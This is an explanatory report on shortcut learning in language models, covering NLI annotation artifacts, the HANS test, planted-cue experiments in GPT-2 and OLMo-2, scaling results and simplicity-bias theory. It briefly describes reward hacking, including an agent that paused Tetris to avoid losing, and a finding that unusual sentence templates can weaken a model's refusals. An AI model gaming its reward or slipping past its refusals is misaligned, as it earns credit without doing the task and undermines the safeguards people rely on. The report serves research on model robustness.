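# Why Large Language Models Learn Shortcuts: The Missing Theory and What It Would Have to Explain

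## What shortcut learning is, and the explanation that is missing

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a rule that works on its training examples but fails elsewhere. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to detect grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers have also called this behaviour dataset bias, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but relied on involuntary cues from its handler. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the overview that gave the subject its current name, collected cases from vision, language, game playing and hiring software and argued that they share one underlying problem.

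Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, take shortcuts too. Theorists have proved how training can lead very small networks to take shortcuts, but nobody has a comparable account for language models.

### A model that reads "not" as "contradiction"

In natural language inference, a model is given one sentence, the premise, and labels a second, the hypothesis, as an entailment (definitely true), a contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (possibly true). For the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

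The workers had habits, such as adding a negation to write a contradiction, which is a quick way to make a sentence false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" had become strong signs of the contradiction label. They trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

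A model can therefore do well on the usual test without comparing the two sentences. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on MultiNLI for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They sorted the sentence pairs into six groups by label and whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs were entailments with a negation word.

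Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, tested the cue directly by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The accuracy of the best of their six models fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, where random guessing would give 33%. The word "not" caused only part of this drop. The same model fell to 47.2% when they instead added "and true is true", which contains no negation. Across the six models, accuracy fell 3 to 10 points further with the "not" version than with the other. The rest of the drop came from adding any words at all, perhaps because they make the hypothesis look less like the premise.

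Resemblance to the premise is also a cue, and the best-known test in this area makes it unreliable. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. This rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It also covers two narrower rules, for hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause of it. The rules give the right answer on only half the pairs.

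All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested scored high on MultiNLI. They were nearly perfect on the first half of HANS but mostly scored under 10% on the second half, where chance is 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested larger models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three rules, and on an added set built around negation words.

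In this example, the *shortcut* is the decision rule "all words shared, therefore entailment". It works on the training distribution but fails on inputs where its cue no longer predicts the right answer. The *core feature* is whatever determines the right answer under the intended task, here the relation between the meanings of the two sentences. The *spurious correlation* is the statistical link in the training data between shared words and the entailment label, which the task does not guarantee. HANS is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) test*, meaning its inputs come from a different source than the training data.

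The *counterexample fraction* λ, used throughout this report, is the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the shared-words rule and 261 that contradict it, so among pairs that contain the cue, λ is 261/2,419, or about 0.11. Among all of MultiNLI's roughly 400,000 pairs, the same 261 make up fewer than one in a thousand. The choice of denominator does not arise in the mathematical models. For instance, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give every input a cue that points one way or the other. Most real sentences do not contain any given cue, so applying a result about λ to text requires deciding whether to count examples without the cue.

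The raw count also overstates the evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those pairs with a second shortcut, "negation in the premise only, therefore contradiction", and keep the first.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules into nested sets by how well they generalize. Most possible rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail out of distribution, and the intended solution passes all three. In their demonstration, they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left. The network could have classified the training pictures by shape,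 number of white pixels or position. It used position, and no test on pictures from the same source could have revealed this.

### What training does to a network

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For classification and next-word prediction, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Gradient descent* calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes each weight slightly in that direction. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) does this using a small random batch of examples at a time.

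With two possible labels, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the *margin* m measures how strongly the output favours the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to below 0.007 at a margin of 5. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence therefore have almost no further influence on it.

Suppose a model uses only a shortcut with λ = 0.11, on a task with two equally common labels. Its loss is lowest when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 89%. That loss is 0.35, about half the 0.69 of a model that guesses. Each counterexample still produces a large gradient, with a magnitude of 0.89 with respect to the logit, but only 11 in every 100 examples are counterexamples. Because these gradients persist as long as λ is above zero, "stop" is too strong a word when Geirhos and colleagues write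 that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. A theory would have to explain how much the rest of learning slows down, and for how long.

Most of the proofs concern *two-layer networks*, which compute

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x).

Each of the n hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights wⱼ, and replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer takes a sum of these outputs, weighted by aⱼ. Each unit's weights split into a part that points along the shortcut's cue, a part that points along the core feature, and a remainder. This makes the network useful to theorists, who can follow how fast each part grows.

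Language models are *transformers*, which do not separate so neatly into independent parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each. In an *attention* step, it computes a query vector qᵢ for each token i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for every token j that token i can draw on. It weights each vⱼ in proportion to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query and key vectors, and adds the weighted average to token i's vector. A transformer runs many such steps in parallel, as attention heads, and stacks them in layers with small feed-forward networks in between. Which tokens exchange information therefore depends on the text, and training has to shape both which tokens a head draws on and what it copies from them. The shared-words rule needs little more than heads that connect identical words,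 while working out who paid whom requires combining word order and grammar.

### Where a language model can pick up a shortcut

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token, or in BERT's case a hidden one, across a very large body of text, and any regularity in that text can shape its weights. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. In the BERT results above, the fine-tuning data supplied the correlation, but pretraining had already shaped which features were easy for the model to use. The other three models that McCoy and colleagues tested were not pretrained language models. They learned the task directly from its labelled pairs and also failed on HANS, so a model can acquire such a shortcut without pretraining.

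A *prompt* does not change the model's weights. The model reads instructions, and perhaps some solved examples, and continues the text. It can still follow a shortcut, either one it learned in training or one it picks up from the examples. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes how letters, signs, numbers or negation words can become cues when they appear with particular labels. A model may also favour whichever label appears most often among the examples. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, cite such a finding for OpenAI's GPT-3, along with a bias towards answers that are common in its pretraining text.

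In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, a *verifier* (a program or another model) determines whether it earns reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. No one gives the model the correct answer, so a shortcut here is a way to earn reward without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and Geirhos and colleagues count it as shortcut learning. Their example is an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game, which kept it from losing.

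### Three cases that strain the definition

**Predicting the next word.** If a model's task is to continue text, word-pair statistics are part of the task, and the loss can reward a rule that uses them. Suppose a model completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". An answer like this could have two causes. The model may be a poor predictor. Writers seldom follow "cannot fly" with "bird", so better use of the context would have lowered the loss, and the association between flying and birds is a shortcut even by the standard of next-word prediction. Or the training text itself may contain the error, as it does with popular misconceptions. A perfect predictor of that text would repeat the error, and the rule would be a shortcut only if the goal were true statements. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) takes true statements as the goal. It treats associations in the training text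 as spurious features and reports that they cause confident, consistent errors that persist in larger models. The same association can therefore have one λ for predicting text and another for answering questions.

Negation is real evidence of contradiction, and the two are correlated not only because crowd workers wrote their examples in a hurry. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the "not" in "The differential will not grow", which is paired with a premise saying that it compounds to a hefty sum. Changing the director's name doesn't affect the review's sentiment, but removing the "not" changes the label.

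They make the difference precise with two probabilities. The probability of *necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both. The probability of *sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. The director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and so does word overlap as a cue for entailment. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, and admit that this may make every feature of language spurious, since context can modify nearly anything. A model that ignored "not" would do worse at the task, so for cues of this kind the shortcut is using the cue alone.

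Necessary cues are also harder to test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes *invariance tests*, which change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same, from *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. An invariance test works for the director's name. To test a necessary cue, one has to hold it fixed and change its surroundings, which may make the example difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues showed this problem in HANS. BERT correctly classified 12.9% of the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, but 82.5% of comparable high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same family, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that open with "Probably". Some of the well-known failures on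 HANS are therefore probably due to trouble with grammar, and the HANS score alone does not measure how much a model relies on the shortcut.

A model that has memorised its training answers fails on new examples, so the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues classes it as an overfitter. Memorisation is harder to distinguish from shortcut learning in language models, because their pretraining text may include the test. A model that has memorised the test can pass it, and may still pass after someone deletes words that a person would need, just as a model relying on a cue in the remaining words would. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) distinguishes the two by their predictions. If the model is using a shortcut, deleting words should reduce its accuracy less on items it can solve from the hypothesis alone, whether or not it has seen them before, and this advantage should disappear once the words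 carrying the cue are deleted. If the model has memorised the answers, its accuracy should depend on whether it has seen the items before.

A model can also rely on a shortcut while fitting the training examples that break it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a BERT model that reached 99.9% training accuracy even on its worst group, but it still got about a third of new pairs from that group wrong. It had evidently fitted the exceptions without finding a rule that covers them. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

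### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is correlated with positive reviews, but negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its meaning, and a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a *competency problem* as a task where every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

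Real datasets do not look like this, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose a person collecting data starts from perfectly balanced examples but, with probability r, throws out a negative example containing "amazing" and draws again. The share of positive labels among the remaining "amazing" examples is then 1/(2 − r), so a mild bias of r = 0.1 gives 52.6%. Collecting more data the same way does not change this share but makes the bias easier to detect. After about 3,250 occurrences of the word, the share is three standard errors from an even split. Large datasets should therefore contain many small, reliable word cues. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found such cues even in ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment.

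Trained models learn these statistical links between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input and compared the words most strongly linked to a label with those most weakly linked. The strongly linked words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. They concede that a one-word input is unusual for such a model, so the result is weaker evidence of how it treats the same words in a full sentence.

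Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the strict definition conflates two properties. A word is *informative* if knowing it changes the odds of the label. The label is *invariant* to the word if swapping the word for another would not change the label. He built a small grammar of reviews to show that a word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it, and uninformative even when the label is not. Each review has a topic, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and only the verb and the adjective affect the sentiment.

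Suppose that pizza reviewers are happier than sushi reviewers. The word "pizza" then predicts praise, although changing it to "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment. Now suppose that half of the positive reviews negate a bad adjective ("isn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones negate a good adjective. Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts sentiment by itself, but changing either one flips it. A dataset meets the strict definition only if it has this exact balance and its topics are unrelated to sentiment. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, and datasets that satisfy them all become extremely rare.

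Eisenstein advises worrying about correlations that are informative even though the label is invariant to the word, such as the one with "pizza". Finding them takes knowledge of the task, because word counts cannot show whether changing a word would change the label. He also concedes a gap in his account of negation, the cue that started the debate. Negation and the adjective play parallel roles in the miniature grammar, so neither informativeness nor invariance explains why a correlation with "not" should look more suspect than one with "delicious".

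Part of the disagreement is about goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for sorting reviews correctly, but object to it as a measure of linguistic competence. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for explaining shortcut learning. Gradient descent works from the training examples, from which it can learn only how informative a cue is. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on inputs that those examples may not include.

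### What a theory would have to explain

None of this yields a definition that one could check by inspecting a network and its training data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, began with 65 research papers and found that very few used a causal definition of "spurious". Researchers judged correlations by whether they were relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did social harm. In one of their examples, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The token's position differed between hospitals and so predicted how common the disease was. The rule is fine for forecasting prevalence at those hospitals, but it becomes a shortcut when someone wants a diagnosis or takes the model to another hospital. Whether a decision rule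 is a shortcut depends on the intended task and the test distribution, and Geirhos and colleagues say as much when they place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder".

Gradient descent is not guided by intentions, so a theory cannot explain why a model learned a rule by calling the rule a shortcut. It can explain why training favors one rule over others that fit the training data about equally well. That explanation has to rely on factors that exist before anyone chooses a test, such as λ, how often the cue occurs, and how easily the network can extract it. The same preference should also account for the model's successes, since learning an easy rule that happens to hold everywhere is good learning. For cues like "not", the theory must also explain why a model uses the cue but fails to combine it with the rest of the sentence.

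In a review that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, Du and colleagues note "a lack of a solid theoretical understanding of why LLMs learn shortcuts". They cite two proofs for shallow networks, one on the preference for simple features and one on how learning one feature slows the learning of others.

By "LLMs" they meant mainly models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained and then fine-tuned on labelled data. They covered larger models and prompting in a short section near the end. Their statement is therefore mainly about classifiers with a fixed set of labels, the setting most like the one in the proofs, and the theory fell short even there. Models trained by next-token prediction and reinforcement learning and used through prompts are even further from the proofs. When LaBonte and Muthukumar introduced their result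 for a two-layer network in 2026, they wrote that the mechanism in nonlinear models was not understood even for basic target functions.

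## What has been observed in language models

In two studies from 2025, researchers planted a cue themselves, so they could relate what a model saw in training to how it behaved afterwards. In MultiNLI, by contrast, nobody chose how often "not" would appear or mislead.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports that a language model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same grammatical pattern. The paper calls a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb, a *syntactic template*. If most training questions about one subject share a template, a model could learn to choose its answer by the template instead of the meaning.

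To test this, they took facts from Wikipedia, each a pair of names such as Catalonia and Spain. The facts covered 17 relations, including country, occupation and genre, and each relation had its own template. They kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the relation. The country template, for instance, was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 such examples.

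The instruction-tuned models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly when the prompt used the relation's own template, but only 40 to 51% when it used a template borrowed from another relation. The loss did not shrink steadily with model size. It was 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest. On paraphrases that changed the prompt's grammar but kept its meaning, accuracy rose with model size, from 53% to 84%.

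These losses are hard to interpret because the vague wording left the template as the only sign of which relation a prompt was about. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given Catalonia in the template for "instance of", it answered "province", and the test counted this as an error because the expected answer was "Spain". Given what the model had learned, "province" is a sensible reply. Grammar alone was also not enough, since accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when the researchers filled a relation's own template with random words of the right parts of speech. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can tie a kind of answer to a sentence pattern at all three model sizes. It is weaker evidence that the models failed to learn a better available rule, since the training data contained little basis for one.

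Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training data. Part of OLMo-2's instruction data is FlanV2, a collection that puts examples from older datasets into a fixed set of templates. For each input, they separated the templates under which a model answered correctly from those under which it failed, then replaced words in both sets with synonyms. In classifying tweets by sentiment, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with the altered templates that had originally worked and 48% with those that had failed. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

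The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. The sorting step also produces some of the gap by itself, because a model that misreads a prompt once, for whatever reason, will probably misread it again after someone swaps in a synonym. The researchers also report that an unfamiliar pairing of template and subject can weaken a model's refusals.

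### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a much rarer cue and traced it inside the network. They fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. In the training set, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones, so the counterexample fraction λ was zero among reviews containing a planted name.

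The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72 out of 24,862. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing a misleading name. Even when the cue was both rarer and less reliable, with a name in 0.1% of reviews and λ at 0.2, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. A theory based only on a cue's share of the whole training set would not explain these results, because a very rare cue can still determine the answer wherever it occurs.

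Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching* to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a review containing the negative actor's name, and again with that name replaced by a neutral one of the same length. They copied the internal activity of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the output moved between the two labels.

The actor's name affected the predicted label through a fairly short path in the network. The first feed-forward layer added most of the information about the actor to the vector at the name's position. Attention heads near the end of the network then used that vector to shift the prediction at the final token towards a label. One head in the last layer contributed the most, and two in the layer before it contributed less. Copying only the activations along this path into runs with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy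 loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so a good part of the effect takes other paths. Switching off the label-producing heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point.

In GPT-2, a token's vector can depend only on the text up to that token. If a review begins with excitement about a film starring Morgan Freeman and continues "but I dozed off immediately", the information the heads take from his name cannot reflect the later clause. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. "Decision" is a little strong, because the heads add one contribution to a total that the model computes at the end of the prompt, and the model still classified more than half of the positive reviews with the negative actor correctly.

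When the researchers used the same heads to score individual words in ordinary reviews, they also found legitimate signs of sentiment, such as "good", so the route is not specific to shortcuts. The model seems to lack a later step that corrects the name's contribution in light of the rest of the review. The same failure to combine a cue with its context makes "not" a shortcut. Something similar may happen in written reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that small Qwen models had high confidence at an early stage when the answer came from a hint or a flawed reward.

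### Are larger models more or less reliant on shortcuts?

Research on BERT and related models suggested that larger models rely less on shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT scored 62.5% with 110 million parameters and 71.4% with 340 million. The smaller model without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance. On a second task, deciding whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing, larger models did little or no better.

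Counterexamples account for much of the improvement. Tu and colleagues counted 727 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment, using a looser criterion than McCoy and colleagues, who had found 261. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest word overlap, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Larger pretrained models were thus better at learning from a few counterexamples, but they still needed them. They also needed longer training to do well on HANS, where accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three.

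*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about size, that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Its test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six cues: the three HANS rules, added negations, irrelevant phrases in various positions, and a biblical writing style. The paper tested eight chat models without fine-tuning them on the task. Some prompts contained only instructions (*zero-shot*), others added three solved examples (*few-shot*), and a further version of each asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper drew its conclusion about size for both zero-shot and few-shot use.

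That conclusion rests mainly on Meta's LLaMA2-Chat, the only model family they tested in three sizes. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on the HANS pairs where each rule gives the wrong answer.

| Rule that fails | Zero-shot 7B | Zero-shot 13B | Zero-shot 70B | Few-shot 7B | Few-shot 13B | Few-shot 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words shared | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
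| Unbroken stretch copied | 46.4 | 6.0 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Complete clause copied | 25.4 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |

With solved examples in the prompt, accuracy fell steeply as model size increased. Without examples, it did not. The 13-billion-parameter model was by far the worst on two of the three rules, and the largest model was slightly better than the smallest on all three. Results for the later LLaMA3 models were also mixed. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter one on shared words, 97% to 89%, but did worse on copied clauses, 11% to 40%. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, was among the most robust models tested.

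Differences in prompting explain part of the conflict. The few-shot collapse disappeared when the examples included reasoning, and LLaMA2-70B then outscored the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three rules. The task also matters. Adding misleading negations to a sentiment test lowered the scores of the three LLaMA2 models by 8.0, 4.1 and 0.7 points, from smallest to largest, so the largest model was the most robust on that test.

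The choice of measure may matter just as much. On the negation set with few-shot prompts, the largest LLaMA2 model scored 12.6 points below its ordinary accuracy, while the smallest scored only 3.2 points below. The largest model was still more accurate, at 45% compared with 37%. The smallest model's accuracy had little room to fall because it was only 40% on ordinary pairs, where guessing gives 33%.

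Testing only the pairs where a rule fails has a different drawback, because a model that answers "entailment" too readily will get them wrong whether or not it has noticed the shared words. The average of the zero-shot scores on the two halves of the copied-clause set rises with model size, from 43% to 48% to 56%. But a general habit of answering "entailment" cannot fully explain the results. The 70-billion-parameter model that did so badly in the few-shot test still got 58% of ordinary pairs right, whereas always giving the same answer would have got about a third right.

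The underlying difference is in training. Tu and colleagues measured how well a model learns from labelled data that contains exceptions, while Shortcut Suite measured how a finished chat model responds to a new prompt. Larger models could therefore do better on the first and worse in some cases of the second without contradiction.

A public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse led to a similar sequence of findings. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported eleven such tasks and traced the decline on some of them to an easier task that resembled the intended one, or to misleading examples in the prompt. Wei, Kim and colleagues had already tested Google models of up to 540 billion parameters on the contest tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). On six of the eleven, performance fell with size and then recovered. A decline across three model sizes is therefore a poor predictor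 of performance at a fourth.

### Tests of newer models

The older experiments do not show whether current models still have the problem. Early in 2026, a question circulated online, "The car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" Most chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same kind of question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated how strongly each preferred "walk" to "drive". For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

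Each model's preference curve for the car wash had nearly the same shape as its curve for coffee, but was shifted towards driving. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the curve would have favoured driving at every distance. In six of the seven models, the shift was too small to overcome the short distance. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. Among four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the strength of the error did not consistently rise or fall with size.

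For a wider test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. A small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes a practical constraint and reverses the right answer. Let p_A be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and p_R the rate at which it chooses that option when the constraint is gone. They score a model by its *selectivity*,

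S = p_A − p_R,

which is 1 for a model that always responds to the constraint and 0 for one that ignores it. A model that always chooses the cautious option has a perfect p_A and a selectivity of zero.

They ran this test on ten models in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, but chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where it was absent. It ranked fourth in selectivity at 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first at 0.88, close to the human raters' 0.87, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. When the hidden constraint was that some object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, GPT-5.4 recognised it only 47% of the time.

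Step-by-step instructions made almost no difference to the four models tested with them, although such instructions had helped many models in Shortcut Suite. These results describe only the models' behaviour. Nobody has identified the training text that links short distances with walking, so it is only a plausible inference that the link is a learned shortcut.

In other recent tests, larger models also lost more when the wording changed, though the measures have some of the same problems. *Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in questions about causes and hypothetical events. Nine frontier models lost an average of 29.6 points on one benchmark and 18.0 on another, compared with 27.0 and 11.1 for small models that run on local machines. Some of that loss may come from removing information the task needs, because questions about everyday causes depend on what their nouns mean. *Same Meaning,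 Different Scores* (2026) reworded test questions for 23 models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.84), but the relation varied greatly between tasks. Larger models also usually start with higher scores, so they can lose more points.

Longer reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), more reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it on the old contest tasks, but reduced it on new tasks built for the study.

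Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested whether irrelevant details affect a model's answers to physics problems. They wrote 155 problems in four versions each and used an algebra program to verify that the differences between versions could not change the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

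Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if some version of it reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Of 140 problems, 50.0% were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 25 were sensitive for both, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the problem. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 when the correct value was 6.928. Some of these effects may be less serious than they look, because an answer of 6.9 would be nearly correct.

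A simple classifier trained on the network's internal state at layer 18 of 28 could partly predict this sensitivity before the model had written anything. Given one sensitive and one stable problem, it ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token did so 73% of the time, and 135 problems are too few to show which classifier is better. Disabling four attention heads at layer 16 removed the effect on 20 strongly sensitive problems, and one of those heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or in a DeepSeek reasoning model.

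This looks like the actor-name result, in that a few heads pass on an irrelevant cue. But the physics study measured confidence, and the answers often stayed correct. It also did not show that the irrelevant numbers had ever predicted answers in training, as the definition of a shortcut requires. The study is recent, but the two models it compared most closely date from 2024.

### The facts to be explained

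1. Models that do well on ordinary test data fail when a familiar cue and the right answer disagree. Many studies support this, most of them on sentence-pair tasks.
2. A cue in well under 1% of training examples can control the answer where it occurs, if it is nearly always right there. *One study, on GPT-2.*
3. Fine-tuning can tie answers to sentence patterns in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones are no less affected. *One study, with artificial data.*
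4. Pretrained models can learn exceptions to a shortcut from a small number of counterexamples, and lose most of that ability when the counterexamples are gone. *One study, on models from 2018 and 2019.*
5. A few attention heads can carry much of a cue's influence on the output. *One study of a planted shortcut, in GPT-2. The physics result is similar but concerns confidence, and it did not carry over to two other models.*
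6. Model size has no uniform effect. Its direction changes with the task, the prompt and the measure. Several studies support this, including tests of 2026 models.
7. A relevant fact can shift a model's answer without overriding a misleading cue. *One study, on seven open-weight models, with no evidence about the training data.*

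## Simplicity bias: why an easier feature is preferred

The most common explanation of shortcuts is that networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that fits their training data, and that spurious cues are often simpler than the features the task is meant to teach. For example, checking a sentence for "not" is simpler than comparing the meanings of two sentences. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a feature is simple is that networks prefer it, so it needs a measure of simplicity that researchers can apply before training.

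*Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares networks on artificial logic problems, notes that definitions of "simple" differ considerably. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that even "feature" lacks a general rigorous definition, which is why most of the experiments use artificial data. Three meanings of "simple" matter here. A feature may be easy for a given network to extract from its input, the rule that uses it may be short to describe, or many different settings of the weights may produce that rule. These often occur together, but they suggest different causes of the bias.

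### Easy to extract

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of cut-offs needed to separate the classes. A *linear* feature needs one, with positive examples above it and negative ones below. In a *slab* feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four cut-offs. The paper's artificial examples had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five bands, and each feature determined the label by itself.

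The trained networks used only the linear feature. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values between examples, the predictions became no better than chance. When they shuffled all the slab features instead, neither the predictions nor the networks' confidence changed. This was still true with 249 slab features and one linear one. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing.

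Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for two-layer networks, using one linear feature, one three-band feature and many inputs of pure noise. After a few training steps, each hidden unit's weight on the linear feature is roughly √d times its weight on the banded one, where d is the number of inputs. This gap arises in the first gradients because the banded feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Examples on the left and right push a unit's weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, while on the linear feature, every example that activates the unit pushes in the same direction.

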